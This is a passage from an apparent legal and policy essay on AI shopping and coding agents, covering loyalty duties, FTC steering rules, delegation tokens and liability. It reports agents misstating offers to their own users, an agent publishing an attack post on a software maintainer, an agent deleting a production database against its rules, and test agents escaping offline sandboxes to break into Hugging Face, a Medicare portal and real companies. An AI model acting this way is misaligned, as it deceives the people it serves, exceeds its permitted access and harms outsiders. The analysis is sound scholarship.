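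Anthropic obtained nearly the opposite result in Project Deal, where the stronger model got better prices. According to Particle News' *Anthropic's Project Deal Proves Agent-to-Agent Commerce Works*, the participants' initial instructions had little effect on prices or on whether an item sold. But Anthropic's employees only gave short interviews, whereas Imas and colleagues paid people to write a detailed strategy and let them improve it. Instructions may matter more when users put effort into them, which most people buying a printer probably won't do.

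People also do better when they stay involved. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In half of them, one of the two agents could consult a user, played by another language model, who had to approve the deal. The side with a user gained 13.7% more on average. An opening conversation alone produced about half of this improvement, and a user who answered every question with something like "I'll leave it to you" produced none.

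Agents with a user also committed roughly twice as much misconduct towards the other side, such as misstating its last offer or inventing rival buyers. In 14.3% of games, the agent misled or pressured its own user. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48, and another said it would close the deal in two minutes although there was no time limit. Both kinds of misconduct persisted with the passive user. Neither led to better deals, so a user who looked only at the final price would not have noticed them.

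Part of that increase is unavoidable, since an agent cannot mislead a user who isn't there. But the result weakens the case for the common advice to keep a person in charge. Ana could approve each purchase and still make the wrong decision if she has to rely on the assistant's summary.

When a program acts for an organisation, it may be unclear whose wishes count. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes tests in which a model advises on a research project while the chief executive's bonus depends on the year's profit. In one example, projected operating income was $30,000 short of the $9.8 million needed for the bonus. The model noted this in its reasoning, along with the need for an objective assessment. It then recommended ending the project because the lead chemist had left and margins were under pressure, without mentioning the bonus. Cancelling might have been the right decision, and *Loyalty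 Capture* cautions that leaving the bonus out of a short recommendation does not prove deliberate concealment. But the model was presumably acting for the company, whose directors would want to know that the chief executive stood to gain.

### Loyalty, disclosure and technical checks

The most direct remedy for conflicts of interest is to put the duty of loyalty on the provider, which can owe it even if a program cannot. Wu and colleagues would also hold the deployer accountable, because most models they tested gave better advice when told to put the customer first. They want each company to prove that its own chatbot puts the customer first, since results for one model are a poor guide to how another behaves.

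A provider could produce that proof by running the same request with and without the commission mentioned in the assistant's instructions. Suppose the assistant chose Ana's printer in 120 of 200 runs with the mention and in 40 of 200 without it. The commission would then account for at least 80 of the 120 purchases. Ana could not be certain that it caused hers, but the odds would be at least two to one that it did. Courts would need the exact model and instructions from the day of the purchase, which only the provider is likely to have.

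The duty of loyalty would not help if the shop steered the assistant, because a perfectly loyal assistant can still buy the first thing it sees. Preventing that calls for something more like a duty of care. Li and colleagues built a program around the agent that makes it write down the user's objective before browsing and check the evidence before buying. This raised GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate from 11.7% to 66.7% on a sample of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from zero to 80% in the enlarged catalogue. The smaller Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2% with the same checks and 22.9% after extra training. *Loyal Agents* (2026) takes the training approach further with 10,298 test cases on whether agents protect their principals' money, rights and decisions.

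Disclosing commissions is a more modest remedy and has a precedent. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 FTC complaint against the website LendEDU as an example of the rule that a ranking must not look objective if companies paid for their places in it. But in their experiment the model omitted the sponsorship about two thirds of the time, which suggests that a provider should not leave disclosure to the model. The app could instead display the commission automatically next to the price. If the assistant can pay without asking, the user would see the commission too late unless the app showed it and waited for approval before the purchase.

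### The FTC's proposal on hidden objectives

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a general approach to hidden objectives. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have for years marketed their products as tools that give the best answer they can. If a company then steers the answers towards another goal without telling users, it may be deceiving them, which Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits.

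The FTC's proposal is mainly about political and ideological steering, but Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes it as covering any undisclosed objective that replaces the one users asked for or could reasonably expect. A secret preference for sellers who pay commission seems to fit that description. A company could avoid a charge of deception by disclosing its aims, but according to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026), it would have to do so repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously, so one line in the terms of service would probably not be enough.

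The proposal's most contentious part concerns state law. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) traces the proposal to an executive order that required the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when developers change a model's output because of state law. The FTC (2026) singles out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, saying it pushes companies to alter their models' output for ideological reasons, and argues that federal law overrides such a statute where the two conflict.

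Colorado's Act is meant to prevent discrimination. According to the FTC, as quoted in Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the Act requires companies to avoid output that might lead to disparate impacts. Derek Mobley alleges the same kind of harm against Workday. Under the FTC's proposed statement, steering can deceive consumers even if a company does it to obey state law. The FTC could therefore accuse a hiring-software company of deception for adjusting its scores to protect older applicants, even if the adjustment complied with Colorado law. The company might resolve the conflict by telling employers about the adjustment, but the FTC would have to accept the wording of the disclosure.

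The statement might also have little legal force. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) says a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give, and finds it curious that the FTC asked for public comments on one. The statement's emphasis on accuracy also suits factual questions better than shopping. There may be no accurate answer when Ana asks which of two printers to buy, though whether someone paid the provider to recommend one of them is a matter of fact.

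### Consequences for the four views

The view of software as a tool assumes that users can control it, and the evidence for this is mixed. Instructions had a large effect in the car negotiations, so it is fair to hold users partly responsible for what they ask. But telling an agent to ignore a product's position hardly helped, and telling GPT-5.1 to serve only the customer made matters worse. Asking for a table worked well. An ordinary user cannot know which instruction will work on which model. The argument that an innocent seller should be able to rely on the order is also weaker if the seller hid the full price until late in the purchase.

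Agency law has accurate names for many of these failures. An agent that misreports an offer breaches the duty of disclosure, and one that reveals its principal's lowest price breaches the duty of loyalty. But if agents overlook charges as often as they did in the tests by Li and colleagues, many of their orders could be unauthorised under the law's rules on authority. The current failure rates are a better reason to impose duties on providers than to trust programs with them.

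These findings most support the view that the company acts. The booking company's instruction changed the recommendations, and checks that a provider could install prevented many of the bad purchases in steered shops. A provider that leaves out an affordable check looks careless once others have shown that it works. But the provider need not always pay. A marketplace that displays a misleading price should bear at least part of the loss, and a provider can hardly compensate everyone who haggles badly through an agent.

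These experiments offer little support for giving programs a legal standing of their own. Most of the failures became more frequent or less frequent when researchers changed an instruction, a web page or a checking procedure, each of which a person or company controls. A single purchase can still involve a commission, a misleading page and an unclear request. Running the program repeatedly could give an estimate of how much each contributed to a failure, but no customer would pay for hundreds of runs over a 140-euro printer, so the law would have to make the provider pay.

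## Whether outsiders can tell whom a program acts for, and may refuse it

A rule that makes providers pay does not help a seller who cannot find out which provider's program placed the order. The other views depend on identification too. If the program is a tool, the seller needs to know who was using it. If it is an agent in the legal sense, the seller also needs to know whether that person gave it authority. Even a program with its own legal standing would have to show its registration before anyone could claim from its fund.

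A hidden principal can also back out more easily when a deal turns out badly. Riedl and Desai point out that a restaurant troubled by reselling bots may still want to accept an AI agent booking for a regular customer. To do so, it has to tell the two apart.

The number of published connectors that let AI agents make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later, according to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Many of these connectors handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse.

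### A line of text that anyone can copy

The oldest form of identification on the web is the user-agent string, the line of text that Amazon and Perplexity argued over. The program supplies the string itself, and the website cannot check it. A short script can send the same string as Chrome or a well-known AI company's agent. As early as the 1990s, Microsoft's browser identified itself as "Mozilla", the code name of its rival Netscape, so that websites would send it their more advanced pages. Most browsers' strings still begin with that word.

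Some programs copy a browser's user-agent string for innocent reasons. Agents built on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, may send a Chromium string so that pages display properly, according to the draft internet standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026).

Websites can also look at the IP address, the number that identifies a connection, and some providers publish the addresses their agents use. But many providers rent their computers from cloud companies, and websites can't easily tell which business is currently using a rented address. If the assistant runs on Ana's laptop, it has the same address as Ana.

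### Tokens that name one party or two

A website has more information about a visitor who has logged in. Ana could let her assistant into her shop account by giving it her password, or by letting it work in a browser where she is already logged in. Either way, the shop's records would show only Ana.

OAuth 2.0, the usual system for connecting one online service to another, removes the need to share passwords. Suppose Ana wants a calendar app to read her bookings from an airline. The app sends her to the airline's website, where she logs in and approves the request. The airline then gives the app a token, a string of characters that works for a limited time and purpose. The app presents this token whenever it fetches her bookings.

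*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two ways a program can use someone else's rights. If a program deals with a shop for Ana by impersonation, the token it presents names only her, and the shop cannot tell the program from Ana. With delegation, the token names both Ana and the program, so the shop can see that the program is acting for her.

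A delegation token for the printer could have six entries. The issuer is the service that checked Ana's login. The audience is the shop, so other shops should reject the token. The subject is Ana and the actor is the assistant. The scope is "place orders", and the expiry time is five minutes away. The issuer signs the whole token so nobody can alter it unnoticed. If the issuer left out the actor, the same token would let the assistant impersonate Ana.

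The assistant might pass the job to a second program. The new token would then name that program as the current actor and list the assistant inside that entry as an earlier actor. Ana would still be the subject. Under the standard, the shop must base its decision only on the current actor and the main entries, such as the subject and scope. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so a shop should not admit an unknown program just because a trusted assistant appointed it.

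The token is good evidence that Ana let the assistant place orders, but it doesn't show that she wanted this printer or would accept a subscription. A thief can also use an ordinary token until it expires, because whoever presents it needs no further proof. OAuth is widely used on the web, but companies have not settled how to record the actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, draft, April 2026) finds that existing standards do not define a consistent way to do this across token types.

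### Authenticated delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller system based on OAuth. It is meant to let outsiders verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person and that this person has permitted what it is doing.

Ana would first log in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for people's logins, and register her assistant there. She would then sign a delegation token specifying what the assistant may do and when its permission ends. This token would refer to two others, one describing her and one describing the assistant. The shop could check all this with the identity provider before accepting an order.

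An agent's description can include its limitations. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose AI agent logs in to a medical portal to recommend a diagnosis. The portal gives the agent all the patient's records, including a video, as it would a doctor, but the agent can only read text. The agent adds a standard warning that it did not use all the information, and the doctor overlooks it. If the agent's description had included this limitation, the portal could have asked for a person to review the video.

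Turning Ana's wishes into permissions is harder. South and colleagues consider ordinary language too imprecise to rely on alone, so they propose that a language model translate her instructions into exact rules for her to approve. The rule "no recurring charges" would have prevented the ink subscription, but someone would have had to think of it. Users who receive too many requests for approval also tend to stop reading them.

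The system is a proposal, and even if it worked perfectly, it would leave some doubt about who Ana is. South and colleagues would allow the token to rely on an email account, which proves that someone controls the account but doesn't prove that person's legal name.

Permissions also have to stay correct while the agent works. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes cryptographic methods that prevent an agent from passing on wider permissions than it received. It also describes a scheme in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent authorisation is valid. If Ana and her flatmate had both given a household assistant authorisation and Ana withdrew hers, the assistant could keep ordering for the flatmate. The shop would need to know that it no longer acted for Ana.

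### Signed web requests

The draft standard by Meunier and Major has the more modest aim of letting a website recognise the same agent each time it visits. The agent's provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes the address. The website fetches the published key, checks the signature and can then limit, allow or block all requests associated with that address. Someone who copied the address but lacked the secret key would fail the check.

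A valid signature shows only that somebody with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major say that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another. If the signature covers only the name of the website, anyone who sees it can reuse it on a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. A missing signature proves nothing, because most web requests are unsigned.

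Elimelech reports in the blog post *web-bot-auth* that OpenAI already signs requests from its agent Operator and that Google is experimenting with signatures. Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare and the hosting company Vercel can check these signatures. From a signed request, the shop in the printer case could learn which provider's assistant was visiting, but not that Ana had sent it.

### Signed purchase mandates

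Payment schemes for AI agents are meant to record what the user approved. Google's *Agent Payments Protocol* (2025) does this with mandates, which are digitally signed statements. If Ana is present, the shop signs a list of the goods and the total price, and her phone displays it. When she approves it, for example with her fingerprint, the phone adds her signature. If she wants the assistant to buy something later without asking her, she signs a different mandate beforehand. It describes the purchase in ordinary words and can limit the choice of shops, require refundable goods and set an expiry date. The bank and the card network receive a separate mandate, which shows that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present.

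A signature on the final list is strong evidence that Ana approved those goods at that price, although she may not have read the list carefully. A mandate signed in advance is weaker evidence. If it contains only the words "a printer for under 150 euros", it proves that she gave this instruction, but not whether the limit includes the ink. She could have ruled out this printer by requiring refundable goods, if she had thought of it.

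More than 60 companies backed Google's protocol when it launched in September 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how many purchases use it. A month later Visa announced the *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), which uses signed web requests to help shops recognise agents that Visa has approved. Neither scheme covers statements or promises an agent makes before payment.

### What agents disclose in practice

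*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used AI agents as of the end of 2025. For 21, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI. Seven agents published stable user-agent strings and IP addresses that a website could check. Six used strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

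Providers of agents for businesses generally leave disclosure to their customers. The provider of Browser Use, another agent, advertises that its product bypasses anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation suggests. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some products have probably changed since then. Digital Commerce 360 (2026), a trade publication, reports that the lack of disclosure makes it harder for shops to detect fraud and to determine who is responsible when something goes wrong.

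An outsider who knows that a program is AI may still not know whom it acts for. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) writes that the code was clearly AI-generated. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the change. The AI agent behind the account, known as MJ Rathbun, responded with a blog post attacking him.

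The post said Shambaugh had decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The agent had also gone through his earlier work to argue that he was a hypocrite. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and that nobody had claimed responsibility.

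The operator came forward in mid-February but remained anonymous. The Decoder later reported that the operator had apologised to Shambaugh, described the project as a "social experiment" and denied having ordered the post or read it before publication. Without a name, Shambaugh could hardly check these claims or sue for defamation. GitHub may have had contact details for the account, but an email address can also be anonymous.

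Even a well-known company may take a long time to notice what its program has done. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed such incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A signed request could have led the police to Anthropic at once if they had checked it, but the tip was marked as spam, so they may have had no reason to check.

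### The case for a right to send a program

Better identification would help websites block agents as well as admit them, so Pattison and colleagues combine a duty to identify agents with a right to use them. They argue that people entitled to use a website should normally be free to send an authorised agent in their place, with the agent relying on their entitlement. They compare the agent to someone who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot, because a hospital that ignored this representative would be ignoring the patient.

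Websites often forbid customers to lend their accounts to other people, which seems to count against such a right. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend who borrows an account gets something the friend would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas a program would never have been a customer. This reply is convincing if the program does only what the user asked, but less so if its provider earns a commission or keeps data from the visit. Pattison and colleagues would treat collecting training data on the side as a breach of the user's authority, but a website can't easily see what a provider keeps.

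They also point out that the law has long allowed screen readers and ad blockers, which change how people receive a page without the website's approval. Under their proposal, a website could restrict agents only if the restriction addressed a concrete risk, no milder measure would work and the benefits justified the costs. A shop whose servers were overloaded could limit how many pages each agent requests per minute, but it could not block every agent except its own if that limit would solve the problem. Websites would also have to disclose which agents they block and why. One of the paper's authors works for Imbue, an AI company that may have an interest in wider access.

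American law does not recognise a general right of this kind. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court affirmed that companies normally have no duty to help their competitors. Many websites also ban automated access in their terms of service. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity made it harder to treat a customer's agent as a hacker, but left those terms in place. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which Pattison and colleagues regard as close to their own work.

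### The platforms' case for refusal

Platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, have good reasons to want control over agents. They check for fraud by looking for behaviour that doesn't fit the customer, which is harder to spot when a program is using the account. An account can also contain other people's information. If Ana lets an agent read her messages on a social network, it will read what her friends wrote, though they have not agreed to this and her permission does not cover them.

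Agents can also be expensive to serve. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request may cause 20 times as much traffic as a person. At that rate, an agent might open 300 pages to choose a printer where a person would open 15. Agents may also ignore the advertisements that help pay for those pages. Pattison and colleagues reply that most traffic from AI bots still comes from programs that collect training data, and that their proposal would not protect those programs. They cite an estimate that in 2025 these programs produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users.

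Courts have sometimes accepted the argument that outside programs burden a company's computers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000) a US court stopped a company from collecting auction listings with a program whose requests made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. The court treated this as trespass to eBay's property. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) California's highest court rejected a similar claim over mass emails because they had not damaged or impaired Intel's computers.

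Even if AI agents identify themselves as AI, hundreds of them could produce more text than the volunteers on a site like Wikipedia have time to check. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating Wikipedia pages. It identified itself as AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues accept that Wikipedia may refuse such agents, and would also let some spaces, such as support groups, remain for humans only.

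They are less sympathetic to websites that want to protect their advertising income. They doubt that lost advertising justifies blocking agents, since people may legally block advertisements, and they suggest that agents could pay small fees for content instead. The comparison with ad blockers is weaker if most customers use agents, because a website can survive a few visitors who see no advertising but perhaps not a majority.

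### Who invests if agents get access

Platforms also argue that they paid for the infrastructure and should decide who uses it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines how the right to decide would affect investment by users, agent providers and platforms. A provider has to adapt its agent to a particular marketplace, and its users spend time setting it up. The marketplace can then threaten to block the agent unless the marketplace gets a larger share of the benefit. Providers and users who expect this will invest too little from the start.

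Zhang and Xu assume that the three sides divide the gains according to the Shapley value, which gives each side the average of what it adds to the total across every order in which the three could join. Suppose an agent creates 12 million euros of value if the users, the provider and the marketplace all take part. If the marketplace can block the agent, no two sides can create anything without the third, and each receives 4 million. A provider that had to spend 5 million on development would not begin, although the total gains would cover the cost.

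If users have a right to send the agent, they and the provider may be able to create, say, 9 million without the marketplace's cooperation. Under the Shapley value, the users and the provider then get 5.5 million each and the marketplace gets 1 million. The provider would now go ahead, but the marketplace would receive 3 million less than before, so it would have less reason to pay for the fraud checks and servers that agents need.

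An unconditional right would also leave a safety problem. If an agent overloads a website or exposes someone's messages, its provider may suffer little of the harm and so have too little reason to prevent it. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certified delegation, under which a platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was a program. To qualify, an agent would need the user's explicit and revocable permission, and would have to keep records for inspection, respect limits on traffic and collect no more data than necessary. The platform could still refuse any agent that did not qualify.

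This seems a sensible compromise for large shops, but Zhang and Xu's simulations illustrate their model rather than measure a real market. In the model, control by users works better where users and providers create most of the value, and control by the platform works better where privacy or harm to others matters most. The better choice could therefore differ between a printer shop and a social network. It would also matter who issued the certificates, because platforms could write standards that their rivals can't meet. A hobbyist who runs an agent at home may also be unable to afford an audit.

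### Identification and privacy

Ana can compare printers in a dozen shops without giving her name. If her assistant had to name her, each shop would learn what she had looked at and rejected. It could then use this to show her higher prices. Pattison and colleagues therefore suggest that where people may browse anonymously, an agent should by default show that someone has authorised it without revealing who.

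The standard by Jones and colleagues allows a token to represent an anonymous or pseudonymous user. Meunier and Major advise against linking signing keys to individuals, because websites could use such keys to track them. South and colleagues describe credentials that reveal only the facts a particular shop needs. They also warn that a central identity provider may be able to log which services a person uses, so that provider may still see Ana's activity even when shops cannot see her name.

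How much a shop needs to know depends on what the assistant is doing. When the assistant is comparing prices, the shop needs at most a provider to contact if it receives too many requests. When the assistant places an order, the shop needs to know that someone will pay, and a bank's approval is often enough. The shop needs Ana's name if the payment system cannot resolve a dispute. Her provider could keep the name and release it on a court's order, much as a number plate lets the police find a car's owner without showing the name to other drivers.

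I think this is the best balance for ordinary shopping, but it relies on a provider that knows its customers. MJ Rathbun apparently ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that people can install themselves, so there may have been no such provider to ask. A website could let unidentified agents read its pages but require more before they publish or buy anything. This would inconvenience some honest people, including those with good reasons to stay anonymous.

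Police tip lines accept anonymous reports because witnesses may be afraid. They could ask for proof that a person had approved the report without asking for that person's name. South and colleagues discuss personhood credentials, which are meant to prove that a user is human while protecting their privacy. Requiring such proof would probably have stopped Claude's tip, though it might also deter witnesses who did not trust the promise of anonymity.

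## Who answers when a program goes beyond its instructions

Knowing whose program it was does not settle who should answer for an act its principal never ordered. After Anthropic traced the false tip to its own model, the police knew which company to complain to, but nobody at Anthropic had asked Claude to report anything about a murder.

### Three kinds of overreach

A software agent can use bad means to reach the goal its user set. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) gives the example of a payment agent told to reduce transaction costs. It might send money through an intermediary that gets its owner into trouble with regulators. The owner wanted the lower costs and may have benefited from them for months before learning how the agent achieved them.

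An agent can also act outside the authority its principal gave it. The ink subscription in the printer case is a mild example, since Ana authorised a purchase but probably not a monthly charge. Principals sometimes ratify such acts afterwards because the result suits them.

There are also acts that nobody would have approved. For example, neither Ana nor the provider would have agreed beforehand to let her assistant break into the shop's computers and lower the price of the printer. That would also be a bad means to her goal, so the categories overlap, but they lead to different disputes. When an agent uses bad means, the principal may have to give up a profit. When it exceeds its authority, the parties argue about whether a deal is binding. When nobody would have approved the act, there is usually damage to repair but no deal to argue about.

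### The deleted database

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a copy of the system that PocketOS kept for testing. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the task as routine. When some login details did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held both the live database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds.

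The agent's written rules forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested. But the agent used an access token that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses. The token also allowed deletions, and Railway's system required no confirmation. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, therefore distinguishes what an agent's instructions permit from what its access permits, and thinks access usually determines how much damage is possible. In agency law terms, the agent had no actual authority to delete anything. Railway could reply that a customer who hands over a valid token appears to have authorised whatever the token allows.

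Crane told Railway's chief executive about the deletion within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding those bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The AI Incident Database records that Railway later helped recover the data and improved its safeguards. The immediate harm, mostly lost working time, fell on PocketOS and the rental companies, although the rental companies had never chosen the agent.

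Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, contacted lawyers, and put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility. Crane wrote the post in the middle of the crisis and said little in it about PocketOS's decision to keep the token where an agent could find it, except that the company did not know how much access the token gave.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle" it was given. This account is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain an earlier act produces a plausible explanation that need not match its actual cause. The log of the command is much better evidence.

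### Break-ins during tests

PocketOS was using another company's product. In the summer's best-known incidents, the AI companies were testing their own models, so each company was provider, deployer and user at once.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a security test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to work alone and offline set up a message board, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and copied private test data. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

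The agents' written reasoning includes some doubts. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it might lead to a solution. Many agents already had the code but kept going because they had read that the grader also checked how an agent had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and on 21 July it said publicly that its models were responsible. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI later delayed some training and tightened its controls. It called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

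*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that three models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden code. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The instructions also set no limit on where to look.

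Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 outside systems ran, although it had written early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". An unreleased model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points.

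The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone" and arranged for METR to investigate. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, but by September, after finding a fourth case, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

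That conclusion rests partly on experiments. Researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The faulty setup doesn't explain everything either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions even though the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

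### The Medicare portal

The agents in these tests had been told to attack something. An OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website had only been asked to research medical spending, so this is a clearer case of an agent using bad means to reach a harmless goal.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and messages released to parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards of the company's public products tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health research institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and unpublished data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

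Nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of past runs, but waited until 10 September to report it, 83 days after it happened. The team emailed the report to an address for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email was sent.

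OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the breach and for the company's response to it. OpenAI also promised money for cyber defences and a local response team, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to the newspaper's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The company therefore answered to lawmakers and offered to pay for some improvements before any court had decided whether it had to.

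### Detours and frolics

Courts have long had to decide when an employer is liable for an employee who strays from the job. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a cart knocked down a pedestrian in London, and its owner argued that his servants had no business driving there. The judge, James Parke, told the jury that a master is liable if his servants make a detour to see a friend while on his business, but not if the driver was "going on a frolic of his own". The American Law Institute's Restatement similarly treats an employee's act as outside the job if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

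Programs are not employees, so the rule applies to them only by analogy. If DeMott is right that programs have no private purposes, every deviation is a detour and the company always answers for it. Anthropic's findings fit DeMott's view, because its investigators found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents. The Medicare agent, too, was still looking for data on medical spending.

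OpenAI's agents are a harder case. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and information that might be useful to the group. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. An employer whose staff did this would probably argue that they were on a frolic, meaning that they had acted outside the course of their employment.

The argument should fail for software. The exception exists because employers do not control what employees do outside work and should not have to pay for it. An AI agent has no time off, and OpenAI supplied the computers on which the agents ran and could have switched them off at any point.

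A better parallel to the frolic is an agent that an outsider has taken over, for example by prompt injection. The agent then serves that person's purpose, which has nothing to do with its task. Even so, a company that left its agent easy to hijack might be liable for carelessness, as an employer might be for leaving a van unlocked with the keys inside.

### Why hacking law may reach nobody

If a person had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors would probably have turned to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a consensus that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents probably did not violate the Act. It requires intentional access, and no human decided to break in.

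Anthropic's engineers intended their models to break into only a fictional company's machine, which the engineers were entitled to attack. The models' reasoning shows something closer to awareness of what they were doing, but under the Ninth Circuit's ruling in the Perplexity case, a program is not a person who can violate the Act. A prosecutor cannot combine the program's apparent knowledge with the engineers' status as legal persons to obtain a conviction.

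Techdirt compares these incidents with the case of Robert Morris, whose program spread across the early internet in 1988 and disabled many computers. A jury convicted him although he had not meant to cause the damage. An appeals court ruled that it was enough that he had meant the program to enter computers without authorisation. The AI companies had tried to keep their models off the internet, so a similar argument against them is much weaker.

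The argument for intent might be stronger if a company repeated the mistake. In a simulated version of Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A company that knew these figures and left the internet connected could hardly claim to be surprised by a break-in. But a 30% chance is well short of practical certainty, so knowing about it is better evidence of carelessness than of intent.

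State law may be somewhat broader. On 29 September, an advocacy group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access statute (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group is not seeking money but a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". The statute covers anyone who knowingly gains access or knowingly causes it. AB 316 stops a defendant from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it does not establish that the defendant acted knowingly.

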